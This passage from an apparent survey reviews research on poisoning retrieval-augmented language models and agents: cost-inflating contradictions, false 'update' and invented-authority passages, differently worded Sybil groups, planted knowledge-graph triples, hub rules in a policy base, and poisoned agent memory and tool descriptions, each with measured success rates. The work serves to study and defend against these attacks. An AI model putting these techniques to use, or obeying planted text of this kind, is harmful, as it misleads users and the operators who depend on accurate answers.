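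*CODE* (2026) plants a passage containing conflicting claims instead of a puzzle, and the model generates a long chain of reasoning to reconcile them. Across the models tested, this multiplied the number of tokens by 5.3 to 24.7 without systematically reducing accuracy. In one comparison, the count rose from about 1,550 to 7,450 with the contradiction, and to 8,460 after the attacker also adjusted the writing style.

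The planted passage reached the model in every *CODE* test, so these factors describe what happens after successful retrieval. *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains language-model agents to write documents that both get retrieved and make the model use more tokens. The retriever fetched these documents more than 90% of the time, and they increased token use by up to 13.1 times.

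The effect on an operator's total bill depends on how many questions the planted text reaches. If it is retrieved for a share *f* of all questions and multiplies their cost by *m*, and other questions cost the same as before, the average cost rises by a factor of

$$1 + f(m-1)$$

A passage that multiplies the cost of answering a question by 10 adds only 9% to the bill if it is retrieved for one question in a hundred. If it is retrieved for half the questions, the bill is 5.5 times as large. An attacker trying to run up costs therefore needs text that ranks well for many questions, while one who wants to delay replies on a single subject needs it to rank well only for questions on that subject.

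Researchers have measured attacks in which planted text raises costs, but most claims about displacing evidence lack such support. Checking only for wrong answers would miss these attacks, but a sudden rise in tokens per answer should be easy to see. Reasoning can also take up room in the context window, because a model's output often counts towards the same limit as its input.

### What a million-token window changes

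By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had context windows of about a million tokens, according to release notes cited in *The Position Curse* (2026). The six legitimate passages in the laptop example total 2,400 tokens, less than 0.25% of such a window. An attacker would need more than 1,100 planted passages of 900 tokens each to fill it.

But the shop's budget is still 2,000 tokens unless the developer raises it. AWS notes that applications often set limits well below what the model can handle. In the example with two 900-token texts, raising the budget alone would let all five retrieved passages fit, and the reader would see the three legitimate ones. If the attacker had taken all five slots, raising the budget would not help unless the developer also raised *k*.

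Sending much more text can also make answers less accurate. In *CoRA-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 63% of the questions about past conversations correctly when it received the full input of roughly 100,000 tokens, and 71% when a retriever had reduced it to 32,000. On questions about facts scattered through books, accuracy was 31% with the full input and 46% with text chosen by keyword search. On the financial documents, the full input did slightly better than either retriever. The model is old, so the size of these gaps may not apply to current models, but a larger window doesn't guarantee that a model will use everything in it.

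For agents, a larger window postpones compaction. Salle and colleagues found that the task scores of two models with million-token windows barely changed as the compaction threshold varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on a research replication test at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 or more. A model can score well without having kept its rules, however, and a long enough session will still fill the larger window.

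A larger context window also lets an attacker make the system process more text. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that larger windows could lengthen the delays its attacks cause, although it tested models that process images and projected this effect from smaller windows. A developer who sends every retrieved page to the model to keep evidence from being pushed out may end up with a slower, more expensive assistant that still has to choose between 30 days and 90 days.

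## How the model decides between planted and genuine passages

When the model receives both planted and genuine passages, it has to answer from conflicting sources. The passages may contradict each other or what the model learned in training.

### A wrong document against a correct memory

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how often a document overrides what a model already knows. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered once from memory and again with a single document, which contained either the correct answer or a wrong one that the researchers had substituted. The table covers cases where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong.

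| Model | Kept its own answer | Adopted the document's answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 14% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 26% |

A model could get a perfect score on this test by ignoring every document, so the researchers also tested the reverse case, in which only the document was right. The models adopted the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. Planted passages work because models defer to documents, which is also what makes retrieval useful.

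Models adopted a false answer from a document less often the further it was from the answer they gave from memory. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, though the correct dose was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. An attacker should therefore find it easier to plant a false returns limit of 90 days than one of 900 days.

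Confidence gave the models some protection. With *p* as the probability a model assigned to its own answer, its chance of adopting the document's answer followed a rough line:

$$P(\text{adopt}) \approx \alpha - \beta p, \qquad 0.10 \le \beta \le 0.45$$

The slope *β* varied with the subject and the model. When the model's confidence *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, its chance of adopting the passage's claim fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, so even a confident model often adopted the claim.

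Adding four related documents reduced GPT-4o's adoption of the false answer from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's from 29% to 24%. GPT-4 followed documents more when its standing instructions told it to adhere strictly to them, and less when the instructions told it to use its own judgment as well.

### Documents that used to be right

A genuine document can mislead a model if it is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed. They counted a failure only if the model answered correctly without a document and then wrongly after reading an outdated one.

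Outdated text overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the models weren't told to trust the document. Telling them to follow it raised these rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. That result isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 37% because the instruction has such a large effect.

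The researchers then tested whether models could tell when a document had expired. For 50 of the cases, they kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. Their measure is the difference

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{expired}}$$

where *R* is the share of replies that give the document's answer. A perfect reader would score 1, by following the document while it was valid and never afterwards. Dates alone changed the models' answers only slightly. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

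This result may help explain why planted "updates" such as CorruptRAG's work so well. Large models follow an explicit statement that older information has expired, and an attacker can write that statement into the planted passage. Models also have difficulty with conflicts caused by change over time in other settings. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a 2026 study of 32 models, the average rate of complete recall was 18% for these conflicts and 39% for those caused by different methods of measurement.

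### What makes one passage win over another

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that disagreed on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model pairs of pages, one from each side. A page's win rate is the share of its pairs in which the model's answer agreed with it. They tested each pair in both orders because order can bias the result.

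Relevance to the question had the largest effect on a page's win rate. Adding a line that stated the question the page addressed raised the win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the text more confident had little effect or lowered it. Pasting the question at the front of a planted passage may therefore help the passage influence the model's answer as well as get retrieved, as Zou and colleagues suspected.

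Later work found that sources matter more than this suggests. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) attributed conflicting claims to different kinds of source, such as a government or a newspaper, and found that 13 models ranked the sources in much the same order. AuthChain's invented institutions also made false passages far more persuasive. The studies may disagree because Wan and colleagues edited the style of whole web pages, while the later experiments attached a named source directly to a claim.

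A planted passage also works better when it explains away the correct answer. *DenialRAG* removed parts of its planted passage one at a time and tested each version on four models. Averaged over three data sets, the full passage succeeded on 75% of the questions. The success rate fell to 58% without the denial of the correct answer, and to 63% when the denial was moved to the end of the passage. Order within a passage thus made a clear difference, although the position of the whole passage among the others hardly mattered.

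Language models seldom report that their sources disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), almost all replies gave one of two conflicting answers without mentioning the other, even when the text was only about 1,000 words long. The prompt asked for only a name, but most replies still left out the conflict when the researchers removed that restriction.

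### Six passages for one false answer

The number of passages that support a claim should count for less if they all come from one author. Suppose a reader starts with no preference, and each independent source makes its claim *λ* times as likely relative to the alternative. With *n*_f independent sources for the false answer and *n*_t for the true one, the odds in favour of the false answer are

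$$\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} = \lambda^{\,n_f-n_t}$$

If *λ* is 3, six sources for the false answer and two against it give odds of 81 to 1 in its favor. If the six are copies of one source, the odds become 3 to 1 against it. An attacker therefore wants one claim to look like several independent reports. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many.

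Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, used a small Llama model to write six passages of about 100 words for each of 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The six passages supported the same false answer but were "polymorphic", meaning that their wording differed. On average, two passages in a group shared 32% of their combined vocabulary, so a duplicate filter that caught all near-identical copies caught none of these groups.

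The benchmark classifies every reply as the correct answer, the attacker's answer, an abstention such as "Unknown", or another wrong answer. Lee and Kim compared planting copies of a passage with planting differently worded passages, using 500 questions and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Each time, the model received six planted passages, two genuine passages supporting the correct answer, and two filler passages.

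| Planted passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Differently worded | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Varying the wording of the planted passages made the attacker's answer more than five times as common as it was with copies of one passage. But the table doesn't show that the reader treated the copies as a single source. If it had, it should have relied more on the two genuine passages and answered correctly more often than it did with the varied wording, but it answered correctly slightly less often.

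Some of the gap may come from how the researchers prepared the data. If a copied passage states its claim badly, all six copies share the flaw, whereas a varied group has more chances to state the claim clearly. Lee and Kim also corrected the recorded false answer in about a third of an earlier pool of groups to match the answer that the passages mostly supported. If some of the copies supported a different false answer, the scoring would have counted the result as "other wrong". The comparison used only one reader, so the fivefold difference needs to be replicated.

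### Results across five readers

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ordinary attack, the researchers added the six planted passages to the search candidates and let a reranker choose ten. On average, about four of the planted passages reached the answering model. The attacker's answer appeared in about 1% of replies without the attack. The attack raised that share by 13.5 to 20.9 percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers by 8.5 to 15.5 points.

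The next table shows the results for a fixed mixture of six planted, two supporting and two filler passages. The first column of results gives accuracy in the normal system without an attack.

| Reader | Correct, no attack | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
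| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |

The smallest model gave the attacker's answer least often, mainly because it abstained so much. Larger models were not clearly more resistant. On two other data sets, the attacker's answer appeared in 18% to 36% of replies to TriviaQA's trivia questions and 12% to 21% of replies to 2WikiMultiHopQA's multi-step questions.

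### Why these rates are far below PoisonedRAG's

PoisonedRAG's 97% and the 16% to 22% in this table come from different kinds of tests. PoisonedRAG filled nearly all of the reader's five slots with planted texts, so few genuine passages remained. In Lee and Kim's ordinary attack, passages supporting the correct answer reached the reader for about 90% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues had already found that planted texts fail much more often when they appear beside passages that contain the right answer.

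Lee and Kim's planted passages were also weaker than PoisonedRAG's. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the PoisonedRAG texts and tested each one on a model first. Lee and Kim used a much smaller model to write theirs and rejected a group only if three or more of its six passages supported just the correct answer. When they checked 100 groups by hand, 76 met a strict standard of support for the false answer. But the attack rate in those 76 groups was only 3.6 points higher on average, so defective passages explain a small part of the gap.

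Lee and Kim also match answers more strictly than PoisonedRAG, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains the false answer. They require the whole reply to match an accepted form of that answer, after minor clean-up. Their strict rule helps explain why accuracy without an attack was only 28% to 47% across the readers and two search systems. A looser rule raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 points, but it changed the attack results by no more than about two points among questions the reader had originally answered correctly. Matching therefore can't account for most of the difference in attack results either.

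Low accuracy without an attack limits the test in another way. The prompt included a worked example that ended in "Unknown", and readers abstained on 20% to 46% of the questions even without planted passages. A reader that often abstains or gives badly formed answers will also fail to repeat many false answers. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so the lower rates are not evidence that readers have become harder to fool.

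### What the attack success rate misses

Lee and Kim argue that attack success rate (ASR) misses much of the damage because it counts only the attacker's chosen answer. They point out that abstentions and other wrong answers made up 47% to 66% of replies under the ordinary attack. That figure is misleading by itself, because they made up 52% to 71% of replies without an attack. The attack lowered their share by turning some of them into the attacker's answer.

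Of the questions that Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly without an attack, only 30% stayed correct when it received the fixed mixture of passages. It gave the attacker's answer to 26%, abstained on 31% and gave other wrong answers to 12%. Attack success rate (ASR), which counts only the attacker's answer, would therefore capture well under half of the lost correct answers. Some of the loss may come from the removal of genuine passages, because the researchers didn't check how the model performed with the four remaining ones and no planted text.

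Two readers with the same ASR can also fail differently. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B gave the attacker's answer at nearly the same rate, but Qwen abstained much more often and GPT-OSS gave more of the other wrong answers. For a customer with a laptop to return, "I don't know" is less harmful than an invented limit. Part of the difference arose because GPT-OSS ran out of its allotted tokens on 14% to 23% of the questions, and the scoring counted those unfinished replies as other wrong answers.

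### Rival attackers

Questions worth manipulating may attract several attackers who want different answers. Two makers of games consoles, for example, might both plant text for a question about which console is better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark called PoisonArena to test such competing attacks. In each round, between two and seven attack methods targeted the same question with different false answers. They rotated the answers among the methods so that no method benefited from an easier answer.

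| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals | Retrieval F1 alone | Retrieval F1 against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.02 |

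Most of the losing attacks failed at retrieval, before the answering model had to choose between their texts. White-box PoisonedRAG's F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.18 because rival texts took the retrieval slots. GASLITE, which optimises its text against the retriever's parameters, was still retrieved. It also won when the researchers skipped retrieval and gave the answering model the best text from each method, so ranking well was not its only advantage.

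PoisonArena also gives each attack a strength *θ*, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE's strength is 1.69 and black-box PoisonedRAG's is −0.23, which gives GASLITE an 87% chance of winning a contest between them. AdvDecoding, at −0.14, is slightly favoured over black-box PoisonedRAG, even though its success rate is 25 points lower when each attack is used alone. An attack's success rate in isolation is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against other attacks.

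Competition makes it harder for each attacker to succeed but may not help the user, because an attacker can lose to another planted answer instead of the correct one. If rounds of every size were equally common, the success rates in the table would imply about 0.6 attacker wins per round, so a planted answer still won in many of them.

### Do newer models resist better?

*DenialRAG* tested the same five kinds of planted text on successive OpenAI models, with one text per question. The table shows the average results across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

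| Planted text | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-style injection | 45% | 94% | 55% |
| False update (CorruptRAG-AK) | 46% | 84% | 79% |
| Denial of the correct answer (DenialRAG) | 52% | 69% | 40% |
| Invented authorities (AuthChain) | 52% | 63% | 38% |
| Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | 34% | 54% | 41% |

GPT-5.5 resisted planted instructions far better than GPT-5.2, and it also did better against denials and invented authorities. The exception was false updates, whose success rate fell only from 84% to 79%. A model can check a denial against what it learned in training, but it can't use training to rule out a change that supposedly happened later.

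Resistance did not improve steadily from one model generation to the next. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o on all five texts, and GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-4o on three. The scoring rule counts any reply containing the false answer as a failure, so it may penalise a model that mentions the claim in order to reject it. Instructions fooled DeepSeek-V4-flash, from another developer, on 37% of the questions, and false updates fooled it on 52%.

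False facts still mislead strong models in tests without any planted instructions. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented product brands and planted pages praising them among 72,039 real web pages. They gave ten models the same 120 shopping questions and let them search. The rates below cover only cases where the model encountered the fake brand, and they count even a weak recommendation, such as "worth considering", as a success for the attacker.

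| Model | Bare claim | Apparent corroboration | Apparent corroboration, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33% | 47% | 43% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36% | 44% | 38% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59% | 65% | 47% |

The corroborated pages added ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback to the same claim, which raised the rate for eight of the ten models. Each percentage seems to be based on about 60 cases, so small differences mean little, but the rise for Claude Opus 4.8 is large. As with the shop's returns policy, the models could not have learned about an invented brand in training, so they had only the pages to judge by.

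When warned about manipulation, the models searched for and opened new, independent evidence about the brand in 17% of cases, up from about 2% without the warning. They checked bare and apparently corroborated claims equally often, but still recommended the brand in 29% of cases with a bare claim and 39% with apparent corroboration.

The researchers tested two models with reasoning on and off, and both recommended the fake brand less often when they reasoned before answering. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate fell from 48% to 38% for Kimi-K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B. With reasoning and the cautionary prompt together, the rates fell to 21% and 24%.

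A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor predictor of how well it handles false information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested models by putting false premises into users' questions about the news, rather than by planting passages. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions. When the questions contained false premises, Grok 4 answered 70% correctly and GPT-5 answered 19% correctly.

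## Knowledge graphs, databases and agents

Most of the experiments so far test systems that search a flat collection of passages. Many systems read from a more structured source, such as a graph of linked facts, a rule base or a record of an agent's earlier work. Some also search several times, or act on what they find. The three attacks still apply, but planted text has to get through different steps before it does harm.

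### How one false link changes a chain of reasoning

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them. A shop's graph might contain (laptop, belongs to, electronics) and (electronics, has return limit, 30 days). The system follows both links to answer the customer's question about returning a laptop.

Suppose the shop does give business equipment a 90-day limit. An attacker who plants the single triple (laptop, belongs to, business equipment) can get the answer "90 days" without stating a false limit anywhere, and someone who checked the limit for business equipment would find it correct. The same false link could also spoil answers about laptop warranties or repair fees if those depend on the product's category.

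Longer chains give an attacker more places to intervene. If the chance of corrupting link *i* is *p*ᵢ, and the links are independent, the chance that a chain of *h* links contains at least one false one is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{h}(1-p_i)$$

With a 20% chance per link, that is 20% for one link and 49% for three.

In graph-based RAG, software usually builds the graph from ordinary documents. Microsoft's GraphRAG has a language model read each chunk, extract the entities and relations, and describe them. It then groups closely linked entities into communities and summarises each community. Local search starts from the entities whose descriptions best match the question, while global search ranks the community summaries. An attacker therefore still plants ordinary text, but what ends up in the graph depends on the model that extracts it.

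### Why ordinary poisoning weakens on a graph

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on an ordinary RAG system and on three graph-based designs. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o judged that the answer supported the attacker's choice. The table shows averages across three data sets, where most questions require several facts to answer.

| Attack | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search | LightRAG, local search | HippoRAG 2 |
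|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 45.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 54.1% | 18.7% | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 10.7% | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 72.2% | 31.7% | 65.3% | 61.7% |

The four attacks have similar success rates on ordinary RAG but very different ones on graph-based RAG. PoisonedRAG loses half of its success rate under local search and most of it under global search, where a few planted texts can hardly change the summary of a whole community.

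Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, suggest two reasons for the drop. First, the extracting model may leave out part of the planted text, and when it is given genuine and planted text together, it tends to write the accurate description. Second, GraphRAG ranks relations partly by how many links their entities have, and a newly planted entity has few. Chen and colleagues add that the question pasted at the front of a PoisonedRAG text to get it retrieved contains no complete fact to extract, so it contributes little to the graph.

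Liang and colleagues themselves measured a smaller drop in attack success rate, from between 70% and 97% on ordinary RAG to between 58% and 68% on GraphRAG. But their formula counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Unless they removed the questions that the system gets wrong without an attack, those figures include its ordinary mistakes, which are common on multi-step questions.

CorruptRAG was written for flat collections, yet it surprisingly did about as well as GRAGPoison, which Liang and colleagues designed for graphs. CorruptRAG's claim that a new answer has replaced an old one is a relation between two facts, so it may survive extraction better than a bare false claim.

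### Attacks written for graphs

GRAGPoison looks for links that several target questions share. For example, questions about how to detect and how to mitigate the computer worm Stuxnet both depend on which technique the worm uses to run its code. Replacing that link with a false one produces misleading answers to both questions.

The attacker can't see the graph, so they first use a language model to break each target question into steps and guess the links involved. They pick the link that the most questions depend on, remove those questions from the list and repeat until every question is covered. For each chosen link, they plant a rival link and an explanation, with a date, of why the old one no longer holds. Finally, they invent more entities and connect them to the false one, which gives that entity more links and places it in a community that the search is likely to select.

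When GPT-4o wrote the text, GRAGPoison led to wrong answers for 76% to 96% of questions on GraphRAG across four data sets, compared with 58% to 68% for PoisonedRAG. Each planted link affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. When Liang and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the graph, adding three supporting relations to invented neighbours raised the success rate by 40% to 60% over adding none.

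GRAGPoison used less planted text than PoisonedRAG, but the paper's results don't support the 68% reduction stated in its introduction. On the geographical questions, GRAGPoison used about 105 tokens per question and PoisonedRAG used 154, so GRAGPoison needed 68% as much text, or 32% less. On the other three data sets, the saving with GPT-4o was 16% to 19%. The saving also depends on the target questions sharing links.

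KEPo extends the idea of a dated change. The attacker first asks the system the question to learn its current answer. A language model then writes a history that starts with an invented earlier state, continues with the true fact, and ends with the false one, dated to the time of the attack. Because the history includes the true fact, the extracted triples connect to the genuine part of the graph.

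Chen and colleagues justify this with conditional perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text *Y* is to a language model that has already read *X*:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

where |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. They argue that the history makes the false claim a natural continuation of the facts, so the whole text scores lower than the claim alone. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the measure is an average over tokens. Surrounding a claim with predictable sentences lowers the average even if the claim itself is as surprising as before.

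Their experiment is better evidence. On one data set with LightRAG, the attack with the full history succeeded on 63.3% of questions under local search. Removing the story on both sides of the true fact reduced this to 36.6%. But KEPo succeeded on only 10.3% of the multi-step questions in MuSiQue when GraphRAG used global search, and no other attack did noticeably better.

### A test on building regulations

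*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis from November 2026, compared text and graph poisoning in a single system. It used LightRAG, which searches both passages and an automatically built graph, on the UK government's guidance to its building regulations. The 150 questions covered details such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

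A run counted as a success only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted every required value and was not a refusal. A target counted only if at least two of its three runs succeeded. With five planted passages per question, PoisonedRAG-style text succeeded on 33 of the 150 targets (22%). An adaptation of GRAGPoison succeeded on 22 (15%).

He had predicted the opposite before running the tests. The result is a reason to doubt that graphs are the easier target, but it doesn't show that they are harder, because the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the seven planned tests. The adapted attack also lacked two of GRAGPoison's strengths. Liang and colleagues found that the claim of a recent change was the most influential part of GRAGPoison's cover story, but the adapted attack's story was about which buildings a rule applies to. Also, only 60 of the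 143 targets that both attacks could poison shared the attacked entity with another target. Among those 60, the text attack succeeded on 11 and the graph attack on nine.

Even a single planted passage reached the answer's references every time, so retrieval did not limit the text attack. As the number of planted passages rose from one to five, their share of the references grew from about 22% to 42%, but the number of genuine references also grew. The model therefore still received the correct evidence, which probably explains much of the gap between 22% here and the higher rates in other studies.

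The strict score also leaves out a good deal of damage. With five passages per question, about 60% of answers contained none of the required values, while in a clean run the system answered 84% to 90% of questions correctly. A user would not have noticed the damage from the tone of the answers, because poisoning lowered accuracy among the answered questions by 22 percentage points but the share of firmly worded answers by only four.

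In a separate test, He planted fake notices of a 2026 amendment to three provisions. All 18 answers repeated the false value and the claim that it had replaced the original. None counted as a successful attack, because the answers still mentioned the true value as the old rule. One gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 text, then told the reader that 900 mm now applied, which is the number a builder would follow.

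The graph gave planted claims a second way into the prompt. LightRAG gives the model both passages and the descriptions of entities and relations that it wrote while building the graph. In some runs a filter removed every planted passage, but the attack still occasionally succeeded. He captured the full prompt three times for each of two questions where this happened. In all six captures, the false claim appeared in the graph descriptions but not in the passages. The descriptions did not record which document they came from. Removing a planted document's passages from a graph-based system may therefore not end the attack, because the graph can still contain what the model extracted from them.

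### Records in policy bases and tables

A policy rule, a support ticket or a row in a table usually reaches the model in one of two ways. Software can write out the record's fields as text, embed it and search by similarity, as it would for any passage. Or it can run an exact query, such as one that looks up the return limit in the laptop row, and paste the result into the prompt. Persuasive wording doesn't affect which rows an exact query returns, so the attacker has to change the row or add one that meets the query's conditions.

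Similarity search over records has a distinct weakness when the store is small and all its records concern one subject. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated military system in which a language model directs drones, ground vehicles and a robot guarding a set of gates. The system holds 60 rules and fetches the three most similar to each command.

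The planted rule named every type of vehicle, included common words such as "perimeter" and "checkpoint", and ordered everything to one gate. This wording puts its embedding near the centre of the commands an operator might give, much as Zhong and colleagues targeted the centre of questions in general. For the command to secure all the gates, the planted rule scored 0.844 and the best genuine rule scored 0.832.

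That single rule reached the model for 17 of 20 commands. With 61 rules and three slots, an average rule would appear for one command in 20, so the planted rule is a hub. Five planted rules filled an average of 2.65 of the three slots, a form of context window stuffing that leaves almost no room for genuine policy.

The 85% is limited evidence because the test was small. The attacker knew the embedding model, all 20 commands belonged to one scenario, and 19 of them mention a gate. The attacker had to know what nearly all the commands would be about, though not the exact command. In a shop's rule base, a rule mentioning returns, refunds, exchanges and every product line might match most questions about returns, but would have no such advantage for questions about opening hours.

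Solanki and colleagues describe the attack as corrupting mission decisions, but they counted a mission as failed whenever a planted rule was in the prompt. They didn't measure whether the vehicles went to the wrong gate.

### Systems that search again

A system that searches repeatedly has more chances to find contradicting evidence, but it can also base later searches on a bad result. Suppose a planted page attributes the 90-day limit to an invented "Laptop Returns Charter", and the assistant searches for that name to check it. No honest page mentions the charter, so the attacker's other pages are the only ones that match the name in the second search.

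The RSB benchmark shows that extra steps don't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues took texts written for the basic system and tested them on more elaborate designs. SuRe summarises the retrieved passages separately for each candidate answer. Adaptive-RAG bases its search method on how complex the question seems. IRCoT alternates searching with steps of reasoning, and RQ-RAG refines the question as it goes. FLARE searches only when the model is unsure of its answer. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions.

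| Planted text | Basic RAG | SuRe | Adaptive-RAG | IRCoT | RQ-RAG | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 48% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 11% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 63% | 83% | 87% | 73% | 12% |
| Order to give the false answer | 94% | 67% | 94% | 94% | 71% | 4% |
| Passage discouraging any answer | 87% | 21% | 87% | 87% | 11% | 5% |

Alternating between searching and reasoning, as IRCoT does, made almost no difference. RQ-RAG nearly eliminated refusals but did slightly worse than the basic system against PoisonedRAG. That would make sense if RQ-RAG's searches bring in different passages, because one useful passage is enough to prevent a refusal but may not stop the system from giving a false answer.

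Zhang and colleagues attribute the largest drop to adaptive retrieval, but the two adaptive systems had quite different results. Adaptive-RAG, which also adjusts its searching to the question, stayed close to the basic system. The drop came from FLARE, which skips some searches, but skipping them lowers accuracy when the corpus is good. After the researchers added 30 correct texts for each question, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack, compared with 89% for the basic system.

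Attacks also weakened in RSB's simulated conversations, which split each target question into smaller ones and rewrite the last one before searching. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 44%, and that of CorruptRAG-AK from 88% to 48%. Weaker retrieval of the poisoned texts explains part of this, since PoisonedRAG's retrieval F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.65.

The conversational results for attacks that try to cause refusals are much harder to interpret. Phantom scored 73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% with Gemini 2.0 Flash even though its retrieval F1 was zero, so the models were evidently refusing for other reasons. Planted orders to refuse scored 80%, also with Claude, but this is weak evidence that the orders worked, because most of those refusals might have happened without them.

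### Memory that an agent copies from

An agent can search its long-term memory as it would a corpus. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested store earlier requests with their solutions, retrieve those most similar to a new task, and use them as examples. A planted entry therefore gives the agent a procedure to copy, in addition to any claims the entry contains.

Because retrieval depends on how similar the requests are, the researchers could adapt texts such as PoisonedRAG's with few changes. They tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column averages all seven.

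| Planted memory entry | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 83% | 4% | 16% | 59% | 39% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 25% | 47% | 39% | 67% | 47% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, adapted | 51% | 66% | 84% | 94% | 71% |
| Order to refuse, adapted | 86% | 43% | 82% | 79% | 74% |

The attacks' success rates vary from 4% to 94%, although the paper concludes that known and adapted attacks do similarly well. A model's resistance to one kind of planted memory is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Claude almost completely resisted AgentPoison, the only one of the four attacks originally designed for agents, but followed the CorruptRAG entry two times in three.

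Memory can also prolong an attack. If the shop's assistant reads a planted page, refunds a two-month-old laptop and saves the case as a successful solution, it can use that case as an example for the next customer, even after someone deletes the page. How often this happens depends on what the agent saves and whether anyone reviews it.

Attackers can also influence which tools an agent selects. An agent with many tools chooses among them by their descriptions, and if there are too many to fit in the prompt, a retriever narrows the list first. A tool's description is then open to relevance manipulation like any other passage. For example, a shop's agent might pick an outsider's tool over the shop's own because the outsider's description mentions refunds, returns and exchanges. The agent may then send that tool a customer's details or rely on whatever it returns.

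### Wrong answers and wrong actions

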